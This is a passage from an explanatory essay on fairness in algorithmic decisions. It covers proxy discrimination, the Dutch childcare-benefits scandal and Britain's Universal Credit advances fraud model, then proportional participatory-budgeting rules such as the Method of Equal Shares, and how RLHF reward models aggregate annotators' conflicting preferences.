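In the clinic example, a model given data on who belonged to the minority could have learned both numbers and predicted everyone's need correctly. But institutions usually delete the group label, on the theory that a model can't discriminate by information it doesn't have.

The theory fails because other facts reveal the label. St George's had no record of race, and surname and place of birth did the job. Modern files hold many weaker clues, and these add up quickly. Suppose 5 per cent of applicants belong to a group, and that three facts are each five times as common inside the group as outside it: living in a certain postcode, speaking a certain first language, and having a gap in one's work history. If the three are otherwise unrelated, the chance that an applicant belongs to the group changes as follows:

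| What the file shows | Chance of belonging to the group |
|---|---|
| None of these facts is known | 5% |
| Postcode | 21% |
| Postcode and language | 57% |
| Postcode, language and work gap | 87% |

Real clues overlap, so they would add less than this, but real files contain hundreds of them. The model can lower members' scores without identifying who belongs to the group. If members were less likely to succeed in the past, training reduces the points given for the clues, so members lose points under headings other than group membership. Deleting the clues as well is seldom practical, because many of them carry useful information. A work gap may be relevant to a job, and data on distance from a clinic would have helped the minority in the earlier example.

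The cost algorithm also had a bias that removing inputs would not have fixed, because it came from the target, patients' future costs. The algorithm did not use race, but it did use each patient's past costs, so someone who had received too little care one year was predicted to cost little the next. Adding race would probably have made the scores more biased, because the model could then have learned directly that Black patients cost less at the same level of illness.

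Whether a group label helps or harms therefore depends on what the model is trained to predict. The label can help the model correct for differences in what other records mean for each group if the target is an accurate record of need, but it gives the model another way to reproduce the shortfall if the target is a proxy that understates a group's need. The same question arises for simple medical formulas, such as one for kidney function that used to include race.

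### Fraud checks in the Netherlands

People with low scores can miss out on a nurse's care or a liver transplant. In fraud detection, a high score is the disadvantage, and unequal treatment means honest people in some groups face more checks than honest people in others.

Fraud models also predict a proxy, because the records they learn from show only the fraud that officials caught. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each include 20 fraudsters. If officials check a random half of the first group and a random tenth of the second, they will find about ten cases in the first and two in the second. A model fitted to those case counts will rate the first group five times as risky, although both groups have the same rate of fraud.

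The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-known case of harm from such checks. Parents received the benefit in advance. From 2013 the tax authority scored applications with a risk model and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the model used nationality as an input and gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. The official received no explanation of why the model had selected a case, which made unfounded scores hard to notice.

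The rules that officials applied after a check had severe consequences for families. The authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit, or several years' worth, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many parents received demands for tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes or jobs. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

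The model caused only part of this harm. Officials also ran separate anti-fraud operations that stopped payments to every parent who used a particular childcare agency, and the repayment rule came from how the authority and the courts interpreted the law. The model helped determine which families were subjected to that rule. The same unequal selection would have done far less damage if the corrections had been proportionate to the mistakes.

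### The Universal Credit advances model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a fraud-risk model with milder consequences and much better documentation. It scores requests for advances from applicants for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, who can ask for money before their first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025. The model refers the highest-scoring requests to a member of staff, who approves or refuses them. DWP started using it in 2021-22. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP trained the model on past claimant data and fraud referrals.

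The public first learned of bias in the model from an internal analysis that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained under freedom of information law. The analysis showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. A committee of MPs concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, and DWP promised to publish its analyses.

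The fairness assessment that followed, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares groups by how often the model referred their requests and how often staff then refused the requests it referred. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff refused the request. A figure of 1 means the group's rate is the same as the comparison group's.

| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referral correct |
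|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The results for older people are the clearest sign of a fault. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused a much smaller share of those referrals, so the model was flagging older people on weaker grounds. People aged 66 and over fared worst, although DWP warns that they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. They are also unusual claimants, because at that age people can get Universal Credit only through a partner or by moving from an older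 benefit. When a model is trained to reduce its average error, mistakes about such a small group have little effect on the result. That may be why its flags were so poor for them, but the published figures can't confirm it.

The results for nationality are harder to judge. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff found the referrals correct about equally often for both groups. Wrong referrals must therefore also have been about 2.27 times as common among non-UK nationals, although the similar accuracy could be read as evidence that the model is fair. An honest applicant from abroad is more likely to face a check because other requests that resemble theirs were fraudulent. DWP itself treated the mismatch between the referral and accuracy figures as a reason to retrain the model.

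The department was too generous when it judged the results for couples to be good on the ground that both figures were below those for single claimants. Couples came to less harm because the model flagged them less often, but its flags for them were poor. Staff were only about a quarter as likely to refuse a flagged couple's request as a flagged single person's, nearly the same ratio as for the over-66s.

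In every group, most of the model's flags were probably wrong. DWP estimated that fraud and error took between nothing and £60 million of the £0.8 billion, or at most 7.5 per cent. It also found that requests the model flagged were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in a random sample. If fraud is about as common by number of requests as by value, at least about 78 per cent of the flagged requests were legitimate.

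How much this matters depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Staff do not know that a referral came from the model and do not see its score. They also receive some low-risk requests, so they can't assume that every request is suspicious. These safeguards are better than those the Dutch officials had. In 2024-25 the median delay for a flagged request that staff approved was one day, though the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. Earlier claimants were treated worse. The department routinely suspended claims that its system had flagged, until a change of policy reported in *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. A policy officer at the anti-poverty charity Z2K told Big Issue that suspensions by DWP's review team can last for months.

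The benefits have been modest too. Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, wrote to MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). He added that the department's wider controls had prevented much more fraud. By comparison, Universal Credit overpayments were £6.7 billion in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

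DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep the model running while retraining it. Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* reports that when MPs asked about bias, Neil Couling, a senior official, told them the question was whether the biases were lawful, because "you have to [have] bias to catch fraudsters". This is true in the sense that any selection must treat some requests as riskier than others, but it doesn't justify flagging a group more often when those flags are less often right.

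### What nobody outside the department can check

Age is the only characteristic protected by British equality law that DWP could test. Too few of the people flagged had answered its optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity, and DWP does not analyse a characteristic when fewer than 70 per cent have answered. Deleting a group label, or never collecting it, seldom stops a model from disadvantaging the group, and also prevents anyone from measuring the disadvantage. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

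The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain, looked into the model after hearing that people of certain nationalities were more likely to have their payments suspended. DWP showed the IMA classified information. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says the information provided assurance that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". The IMA took no further action.

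That finding and the referral rate of 2.27 can both be correct, because other inputs may vary with nationality. The absence of nationality from the inputs is therefore weak evidence for the IMA's conclusion that Europeans face no added disadvantage. The conclusion may still be right, since the 2.27 covers everyone without British nationality and the department had promised to retrain the model. Up-to-date referral rates for European citizens would be stronger evidence, but the IMA's published decision does not give them.

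The advances model was the only one DWP had in full live use in mid-2025, but the department has tested others for claimants' living arrangements, self-employment, savings and housing. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and illness across the advances model and these pilots. The group campaigns against such systems, but it based its account on the department's own documents.

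### The live test of November 2026

DWP is now testing AI in a much larger operation, the Targeted Case Reviews that check whether people already receiving Universal Credit are getting the right amount. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to choose cases for these reviews, as Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records. On 19 November 2026 IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to do this. The department says staff will make all decisions, but researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

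On 9 October, the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims its AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals it had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply, which gave no rates and said that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That statement is consistent with both the advances model and the new test, because a member of staff handles a claim between the model's output and any investigation, and because DWP does not class claim reviews as fraud investigations. Claimants selected for a review still have to produce evidence about their circumstances.

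As with the hospital algorithm, much will depend on what the new model is trained to predict. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review can find that a person receives too little as well as too much. Figures in the National Audit Office's report suggest that claimants across all benefits missed out on £3.7 billion in 2025-26 because of their own mistakes and another £1.2 billion because of official errors. A model trained to predict overpayments would send reviewers to people who may owe the state money, without making underpaid people any more likely to be reviewed.

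## How dividing a budget by total satisfaction can leave minority preferences with nothing

The hospital algorithm misjudged people's need, and the benefits model misjudged their honesty. But even with perfect information about everyone, a budget can leave a minority with nothing, because the result also depends on how people's different preferences are combined into one decision.

Suppose a town has €100,000 to spend on projects that cost €10,000 each, so it can fund ten. Of its 100 residents, 60 want only projects of type A, such as sports facilities, and 40 want only projects of type B, such as music rooms. Residents have proposed at least ten of each. A resident's satisfaction is the number of funded projects of the type they want.

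### Three rules for the same ten projects

If the town funds x projects of type A, it funds 10 − x of type B. Each of the 60 then has a satisfaction of x, and each of the 40 has a satisfaction of 10 − x. The most familiar rule looks for the largest total:

total = 60x + 40(10 − x) = 400 + 20x

Every project that moves from B to A adds 20 to the total, so the total is highest when x is 10. The town funds ten A projects and no B projects. A group of 51 would also get the whole budget, leaving a group of 49 with nothing.

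The town could instead make its least satisfied resident as satisfied as possible. That person's satisfaction is the smaller of x and 10 − x, which is largest when the two are equal, so the town funds five of each. This result doesn't depend on how many people are on each side, so the town would still fund five of each if 99 residents wanted A and one wanted B.

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies everyone's satisfaction together:

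product = x⁶⁰ × (10 − x)⁴⁰

One person with a satisfaction of zero makes the product zero, so funding only A projects gets the lowest possible score. The product is highest where its logarithm, 60 ln x + 40 ln(10 − x), stops rising. There 60/x = 40/(10 − x), so x = 6. The product for six and four is about 7.5 times as large as for five and five, and about 9.6 times as large as for seven and three.

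| Rule | A projects | B projects | Total satisfaction | Satisfaction of worst-off resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 10 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Best for the worst-off | 5 | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| Nash welfare | 6 | 4 | 520 | 4 |

A town can debate these rules in the open. The choice of rule is harder to see when someone asks a language model for a fair split, or when developers fit one reward model to annotators who disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes fitting such a reward model as a form of preference aggregation.

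### The Method of Equal Shares

The Method of Equal Shares also arrives at six and four in this example, by giving each resident an equal part of the budget to spend. According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), Dominik Peters, Grzegorz Pierczyński and Piotr Skowron introduced it in 2021. The money is virtual, and residents only fill in a ballot. The steps, as *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* sets them out, work like this in the example:

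1. Each resident gets €1,000. The 60 A supporters hold €60,000 between them, and the 40 B supporters hold €40,000.
2. The method removes any project whose supporters cannot jointly afford it. At the start they can afford any single project, so all of them stay in.
3. It funds the project with the most votes, leaving out voters who can no longer pay an equal share of the cost. An A project has 60 votes, so each supporter pays €166.67.
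4. It repeats steps 2 and 3. After six A projects the 60 have no money left, and the remaining A projects drop out. The 40 then pay €250 each for every B project, and can afford four.

The money rarely divides so evenly. If the groups had 55 and 45 members, they would hold €55,000 and €45,000, enough for five A projects and four B projects, with €10,000 left unspent. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes how the Polish municipality of Wieliczka handled such leftovers. The municipality raised each voter's share on paper by one złoty at a time and reran the method from the start. It stopped when no further project would fit in the real budget, or went back one step if the winners cost too much. In the example, the last project would go to A, because the A group's shares would reach €60,000 before the B group's reached €50,000.

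### What the method guarantees

The method's guarantee is called extended justified representation, which *An Adaptive and Verifiably Proportional Method for Participatory Budgeting* (2023) defines formally. It applies to any group of voters who all approve the same set of projects. If the group's share of the voters is at least as large as the share of the budget needed to fund the set, at least one member must get as many approved projects as the set contains.

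The 40 B supporters make up 40 per cent of the voters, and four B projects cost 40 per cent of the budget. At least one of the 40 must therefore get four projects they approve, and since they all approve the same projects, all of them do.

The guarantee protects more than one member of a large group, because it also applies to smaller groups within it. This matters because the supporters of a real project usually disagree about everything else, so a project that satisfies one of them may do nothing for the rest. Suppose the 40 had other interests too, and ten of them got nothing. Those ten would be 10 per cent of the voters, all approving a B project that costs 10 per cent of the budget, so the guarantee would require at least one of them to get something. At most nine of the 40 can therefore end up with nothing.

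The guarantee does not help a group too small to pay for a project. A single B supporter among 99 A supporters would hold €1,000 and get no project, whereas maximizing Nash welfare would mean funding one B project, because otherwise the product of everyone's satisfaction would be zero.

When projects differ in cost, a town also has to decide how to measure satisfaction. It could count how many of a voter's chosen projects won, or how much money those projects received. With the first measure, the method favours projects that cost little per supporter. With the second, which *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) uses, the method starts with the projects that have the most supporters. Brill, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Proportionality in Approval-Based Participatory Budgeting*, proved that no rule can always provide extended justified representation by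 both measures at once. The Method of Equal Shares achieves a weaker form of proportionality for both. So a town can truthfully call its result proportional even when a group that wanted one large project and got several small ones has good reason to disagree.

### Results from real budgets

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. It began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, and 320 Polish municipalities had adopted it by the end of 2022, according to the University of Warsaw. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes first, until the money runs out. In the 60/40 example, this method would fund ten A projects, just as maximising total satisfaction would.

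Real voters are less neatly divided, but a similar thing happens. In Warsaw in 2021, 39 per cent of voters directed 46 per cent of the money to cycling projects. Another 4.5 per cent voted to modernise a school running track that would have cost 3.2 per cent of the budget, but the city did not fund it. Supporters of cycling projects got only somewhat more than their proportional share. The track's supporters had the stronger complaint, because their proportional share would have paid for the track.

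Wieliczka became the first municipality to use the Method of Equal Shares in April 2023, for a budget of one million złoty (about €220,000) reserved for environmental projects. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023) compares the result with what the most-votes rule would have produced from the same 6,586 ballots:

| | Equal Shares | Most votes |
|---|---|---|
| Winning projects | 30 | 23 |
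| Voters who got none of their chosen projects | 18% | 28% |
| Average number of chosen projects that won, per voter | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Greatest distance from a resident to a winning project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

The most-votes rule would have left the southern part of the municipality without any projects. Much of the remaining disappointment came from the half of voters who chose only one project. Among those who chose at least two, 9 per cent got nothing. Each voter's share had to rise from about 151 złoty to 313 before the budget was nearly used up, because many voters' virtual money could not be spent.

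People who had developed the method did this analysis, although the figures follow directly from the ballots. A more serious limitation is that voters might have chosen differently if they had known the most-votes rule would apply.

The Swiss town of Aarau used Equal Shares two months later to distribute CHF 50,000. Each voter divided ten points among at least three projects, and 17 of the 33 projects on the ballot won. Only seven would have won under the most-votes rule, according to Pournaras (2025). *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* reports that all seven would have been city-wide or in the central district, whereas every district got something under Equal Shares.

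The town's final report, *Stadtidee* (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025), is less favourable than the researchers' assessment. It describes the method as hard to explain, and support for using it again averaged 6.49 on a scale from 1 to 10. About 1,700 people voted, against a target of 5,000. By the end of 2024, organisers had carried out nine of the 17 winning projects and abandoned three. Only 9 per cent of participants had a foreign passport, and foreigners took part at a lower rate than Swiss citizens. The method divides the budget in proportion to the people who vote, so a minority group with low turnout gets a smaller share even if the counting is fair.

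Later adopters have changed the details. Świecie, another Polish municipality, required voters to choose at least three projects, partly because of what happened in Wieliczka, and 17 of its 22 projects won. *Świecie 2023* describes a further rule that excluded expensive projects with little support by requiring a project's share of voters to be at least a third of its share of the budget. One project would have cost 48.2 per cent of the budget, so it needed votes from about 16 per cent of voters, but it received votes from 14.7 per cent. In the Swiss city of Winterthur, Yang and Scheurer combined residents' votes with small groups' assessments of each proposal (*Komitee Equal Shares*, 2025). The Dutch city of Assen has used the method too, and by April 2025 the Polish city of Pruszków had decided to apply it to a budget of about 2.2 million złoty.

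These examples involve small sums and few places. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023) looked more broadly, recalculating the winners from ballots in many past participatory budgets, and concluded that Equal Shares would have been considerably fairer than the most-votes rule. Several of them had also developed the method, and their definition of fairness partly rests on the proportionality it was designed to provide. However, the local results in Wieliczka and Aarau also suggest that Equal Shares is fairer on measures that aren't built into the rule, such as where the funded projects were located.

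### Counting wants by willingness to pay

So far every resident's wants have counted equally. But governments and companies often measure wants by how much people would pay, which gives more weight to people with more money.

Now suppose a B project matters twice as much to each B supporter as an A project does to each A supporter. An A project gives a total satisfaction of 60 × 1 = 60 and a B project gives 40 × 2 = 80, so maximising the total would favour B. But the B supporters are poorer, and an extra euro is worth three times as much to them. If an A supporter would pay €15 for an A project, a B supporter would pay €15 × 2 ÷ 3 = €10 for a B project. The town adds up the offers, gets €900 for each A project and €400 for each B project, and funds ten A projects.

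Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to money from poorer people. Multiplying the B supporters' €400 by three gives €1,200, which is more than €900. All ten projects then go to B, and the 60 get nothing. The weights remove the advantage of being rich, but the losing side still gets nothing because the rule still maximizes the total.

A system that learns what people want from their purchases or bids will wrongly treat a small payment from someone with little money as a sign of a weak preference, unless its designers adjust for income.

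### People who cost more to serve

Some groups lose out because they cost more to serve. Suppose all 100 residents need home care equally. Sixty live in town, where a year of visits costs €1,000 per person, and 40 live in remote villages, where travel raises the cost to €2,000. Serving everyone would cost €140,000, but the budget is €60,000.

| How the town divides the money | Town residents served | Villagers served | Total served |
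|---|---|---|---|
| Most benefit per euro | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| In proportion to group size | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Same rate of service for both groups | 26 | 17 | 43 |

Ranking by benefit per euro assumes that villagers benefit as much as anyone else from the same care, but they still come last because each euro buys them half as much of it. Disabled people can be in the same position if they need an adapted vehicle, an interpreter or longer appointments.

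Spending in proportion to group size only partly helps, because the town then serves 60 per cent of town residents but 30 per cent of villagers. Equal Shares has the same limit, since 40 people whose projects cost twice as much can afford half as many. To serve both groups at the same rate, or to give everyone the same chance in a lottery, the town has to spend more per villager and care for 17 fewer people than the budget allows.

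Whether that is worth it depends partly on who should bear the extra cost. Someone could argue that people who choose to live far from town should accept fewer services, although many villagers cannot afford to move. That argument does not apply to deaf people who need an interpreter, because they did not choose to need one.

Health economists' usual measure of benefit, the quality-adjusted life year, can add a separate disadvantage. It multiplies each year of life by a number that is normally between 0, for death, and 1, for full health. Suppose a treatment costs €20,000 per patient and gives two patients ten more years each. One will be in full health and gains ten quality-adjusted years, at €2,000 per quality-adjusted year. The other has a permanent disability that the scale rates at 0.7, and so gains seven, at about €2,860 each. The disabled patient ranks lower because of the disability,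 even though both gain the same number of years at the same cost. Counting every added year as a full year removes this penalty, but it doesn't help patients whose treatment costs more.

### Lost benefit and majority rule

One objection to proportional rules is that they produce less total satisfaction. In the 60/40 example, moving from a ten-nil split to a six-four split reduces the total by 13 per cent, from 600 to 520.

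But this loss depends on assuming that a tenth sports facility pleases people as much as the first. If satisfaction instead grows with the square root of the number of projects, so that four projects are worth twice as much as one, maximising the total gives seven and three, and choosing six and four lowers the total by less than half a per cent. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm, maximising the total is the same as maximising Nash welfare, and six and four is best under both rules. A planner who adds up satisfaction without accounting for the smaller benefit of each extra project is making a factual error about what people enjoy, and the minority gets fewer projects as a result.

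The most-votes rule doesn't reliably maximise satisfaction, because it ignores cost. Pierczyński and Skowron (2022) calculated that Warsaw could have dropped half of its cycling projects, which had received 32,000 votes, and funded others with more than 200,000. In Wieliczka, the average number of winning projects per voter rose by 10 per cent under Equal Shares. But when projects cost the same and each one is worth as much as the last, proportionality does cause the 13 per cent loss in satisfaction, and a town has to decide whether to accept it.

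Another objection is that the majority should get what it voted for. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) found that Equal Shares tends to drop some of the most popular projects and choose a larger number of less popular ones. In Wieliczka, the four projects it dropped averaged 363 votes, while the 11 that replaced them averaged 219. A resident who saw only the vote counts could reasonably ask why a project with more votes had lost.

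Majority rule is easiest to defend when only one option can win, as in an election for mayor. A budget can be shared, and the 60 would still get most of it. Pierczyński and Skowron point out that under the most-votes rule, even a small group can decide a whole budget. If 30 residents want cycle paths and the other 70 split into seven groups of ten that each want something different, cycle paths win every time. *Computational Social Choice* (2026) says some cities adopted Equal Shares because well-coordinated groups had captured a large part of the money.

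### Strategic voting

The Method of Equal Shares resists manipulation by coordinated voting, since a group can spend only its own members' shares. But individual voters can still gain by hiding what they want, so the University of Warsaw's description of the method as resistant to manipulation is too strong as a general claim. Suppose all 100 residents also want a €20,000 park. If everyone votes for it, each pays €200. A resident who expects it to win anyway can leave it off their ballot, use the park and keep the €200 for other projects.

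This is risky because the park may fail if too many people do the same, and it depends on guessing correctly how others will vote. The Wieliczka figures suggest that short ballots usually hurt the people who cast them. The most-votes rule rewards a different strategy, in which a group agrees in advance to concentrate its votes on a few projects, and this can take money from everyone else.

### Losing once and losing every time

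No method can split a single project, so if the town builds one facility a year and decides by majority vote, the 40 must lose the first time. How serious this is depends on whether the same people keep losing. If the losing 40 per cent were chosen at random each year, a resident would lose ten years in a row only about once in 10,000 cases, and could accept each defeat expecting to win later. But when the same 40 people want B every year, they lose all ten votes and pay taxes for ten facilities they never wanted.

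The town can avoid this by keeping an account for each group from year to year. Each year it credits A supporters with 0.6 of a project and B supporters with 0.4, builds for the side with more credit, and deducts one project from that side's account. Over five years it builds A, B, A, B and A, after which both accounts are at zero and the cycle starts again.

Keeping such an account means recording what people wanted and what they received, and deciding what happens when they move away or change their minds. A system that handles each decision separately has none of this information, so it treats a group's tenth defeat in a row the same as its first.

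## How training on human preferences turns a majority view into the default

Developers of language models combine people's conflicting preferences during post-training, in a way that is harder to inspect than a town's written rule for dividing its budget. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), converts annotators' choices into a single score for each answer. This can turn a slim majority among annotators into an answer that nearly every user gets.

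### From comparisons to a single score

When developers fit a reward model to annotators' choices between pairs of answers, they usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It is the earlier formula for noisy choice with two options, with scores in place of utilities and b set to 1. Training looks for the scores that make the following loss as small as possible, added up over all the comparisons:

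loss = ln(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer A and 45 prefer B. Raising A's score relative to B's reduces the loss on 55 comparisons and increases it on the other 45. The total loss is lowest when the formula predicts a 55 per cent preference for A, which happens when A's score is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, higher than B's.

The formula would fit equally well if all 100 annotators had the same slight preference for A and sometimes made mistakes. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgment. That is reasonable when annotators are checking a sum, but less so when they disagree about how blunt an answer should be or what a wedding looks like.

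### How 55 per cent becomes 99.8 per cent

So far the 45 have lost little, because a gap of 0.20 is small. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this step. If the training works perfectly, the result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(t × score)

where t is the tilt strength. A weaker penalty means a higher t. With the gap of 0.20, the model gives answer A this often:

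| Tilt strength | Base model gave A 50% of the time | Base model gave A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 10 | 88% | 45% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 98% |

At a tilt strength of 1, if the base model is equally likely to give A or B, the trained model reproduces the annotators' split. At a strength of 30, people who want B get it about once in 400 requests. The second column shows that the base model's starting probabilities also matter, but a strong enough tilt outweighs them.

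*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, fitting one model to pooled labels has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and following that person's choice. Pooling alone is therefore roughly proportional, and most of the amplification in the table comes from the tilt.

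*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that a model trained with no penalty gives the majority's answer to every request, even when annotators split 51–49. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this "preference collapse". The 2024 paper proposes a different penalty, designed to make the model's answers match the annotators' split. However, matching the split satisfies fewer users on average. If 55 per cent of users want A and everyone gets A, 55 per cent are satisfied. If the model gives A 55 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent, regardless of who is asking, 50.5 per cent are satisfied on average. Some of the minority then get the answer they want, but many users on both sides do not.

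Averaging preferences can also hurt minorities even without any added tilt toward the majority. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found that a single averaged reward served minority preference groups systematically worse. The test used controlled preference data and changed only the reward model, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in a finished product.

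### Why compromise answers score well

Most requests have many possible answers, and an old voting rule, the Borda count, describes which ones the reward model will favour. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random answer from the pool of candidates. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, the rewards rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

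When the loss is at its minimum, a small change to any answer's reward makes no difference to the loss. Calculus shows that this happens only when the answer's predicted win rate against the pool equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. The same function converts reward into predicted win rate for every answer, and a higher reward always gives a higher predicted rate. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

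*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequences with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red, then green, then blue. The other three prefer blue, then red, then green.

| Colour | Comparisons won against the other two colours, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Red | 7 |
| Blue | 6 |
| Green | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. The paper treats this as a defect because the majority's favourite lost. But the two people in the minority ranked blue last, and all five ranked red first or second. If blue stood for an answer that demeaned the minority, many people would call this result a success.

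Under the same rule, an answer that only a minority wants loses most of its comparisons because most annotators rank it low, however much it matters to the people who chose it. For example, annotators can rank a community's own account of its history below a bland summary.

This protection is fragile. In the colour example, red beats blue only if the minority makes up more than a third of the annotators. The result also depends on green, which nobody ranks first. Without green, blue wins 3–2. If the pool contains three near-identical shades of green, a minority of just over a fifth is enough for red to win, because every annotator prefers red to all the greens, while the minority prefers all the greens to blue. Language models often produce near-duplicates because they can phrase the same answer in many ways. Whether a minority's objection counts can therefore depend on the number of paraphrases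 in the pool. One proposed repair gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but someone then has to decide how similar answers must be to count as close.

A real reward model can't score every answer independently, because it has to generalise to answers that nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, as a result, a reward model built on a fixed set of features can give the lower score even to an answer that every annotator preferred.

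### Voting on the labels first

Developers often collect several judgments of the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. A 55–45 split in favour of A then enters the training data as a win for A, just as a 100–0 split would. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the colour example, blue beats red and green by three votes to two each, so blue now comes first and the minority gets the colour it ranked last.

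A reward model can reflect disagreement only if its training data records it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) used four public datasets with several judgments per comparison, so it could train reward models on the share of judgments favoring each option rather than only on which option won.

### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer someone chose but not how much they cared. Suppose 60 users would get a utility of 0.1 from answer A and nothing from B, while 40 would get 1 from B and nothing from A. The average utility is 0.06 if everyone gets A and 0.40 if everyone gets B. If people choose very reliably (b = 50), A wins about 60 per cent of comparisons and training favours it. If they choose less reliably (b = 5), the 60 often pick B by accident because they hardly care, and B wins 62 per cent. Some noise in people's choices is useful here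 because it reflects how strongly they feel.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility this missing information can cost. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Choosing A in the example gives a ratio of about 6.7. For large values of b, their bounds are:

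| Method | No limit on drift from the base model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Best guarantee possible with one comparison per user | About b/2 | About b/2 |
| Standard RLHF | At least about b, at most a multiple of b² | Can grow exponentially with b, or have no bound |
| Nash learning, which uses pairwise preferences without a single score | About b/2 | About b/2 |

The exponential loss was alarming because developers do limit how far a model drifts from the base model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues traced the loss to a mismatch between the answers that annotators compared and the answers that the base model tends to give. If there is no mismatch and extreme rewards are capped, the distortion of RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible. With a mismatch, it grows roughly in proportion to b times the size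 of the mismatch. They conclude that RLHF is a "decent utilitarian aligner".

The reply suggests that the exponential result is an avoidable fault in how developers gather data. It also gives them a reason to collect fresh comparisons for each new model, because comparisons of an older model's answers may not match what the new one writes. But both papers measure average utility, which can be high even when a minority gets nothing, as happened with the town's ten sports facilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a worst case in which a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. Following a random annotator then usually means following the majority. The researchers did not find this pattern in the four sets of real preferences they examined.

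Asking each annotator for more than one comparison would help. When each person makes only one, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these populations apart, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences.

### Whose judgments the labels record

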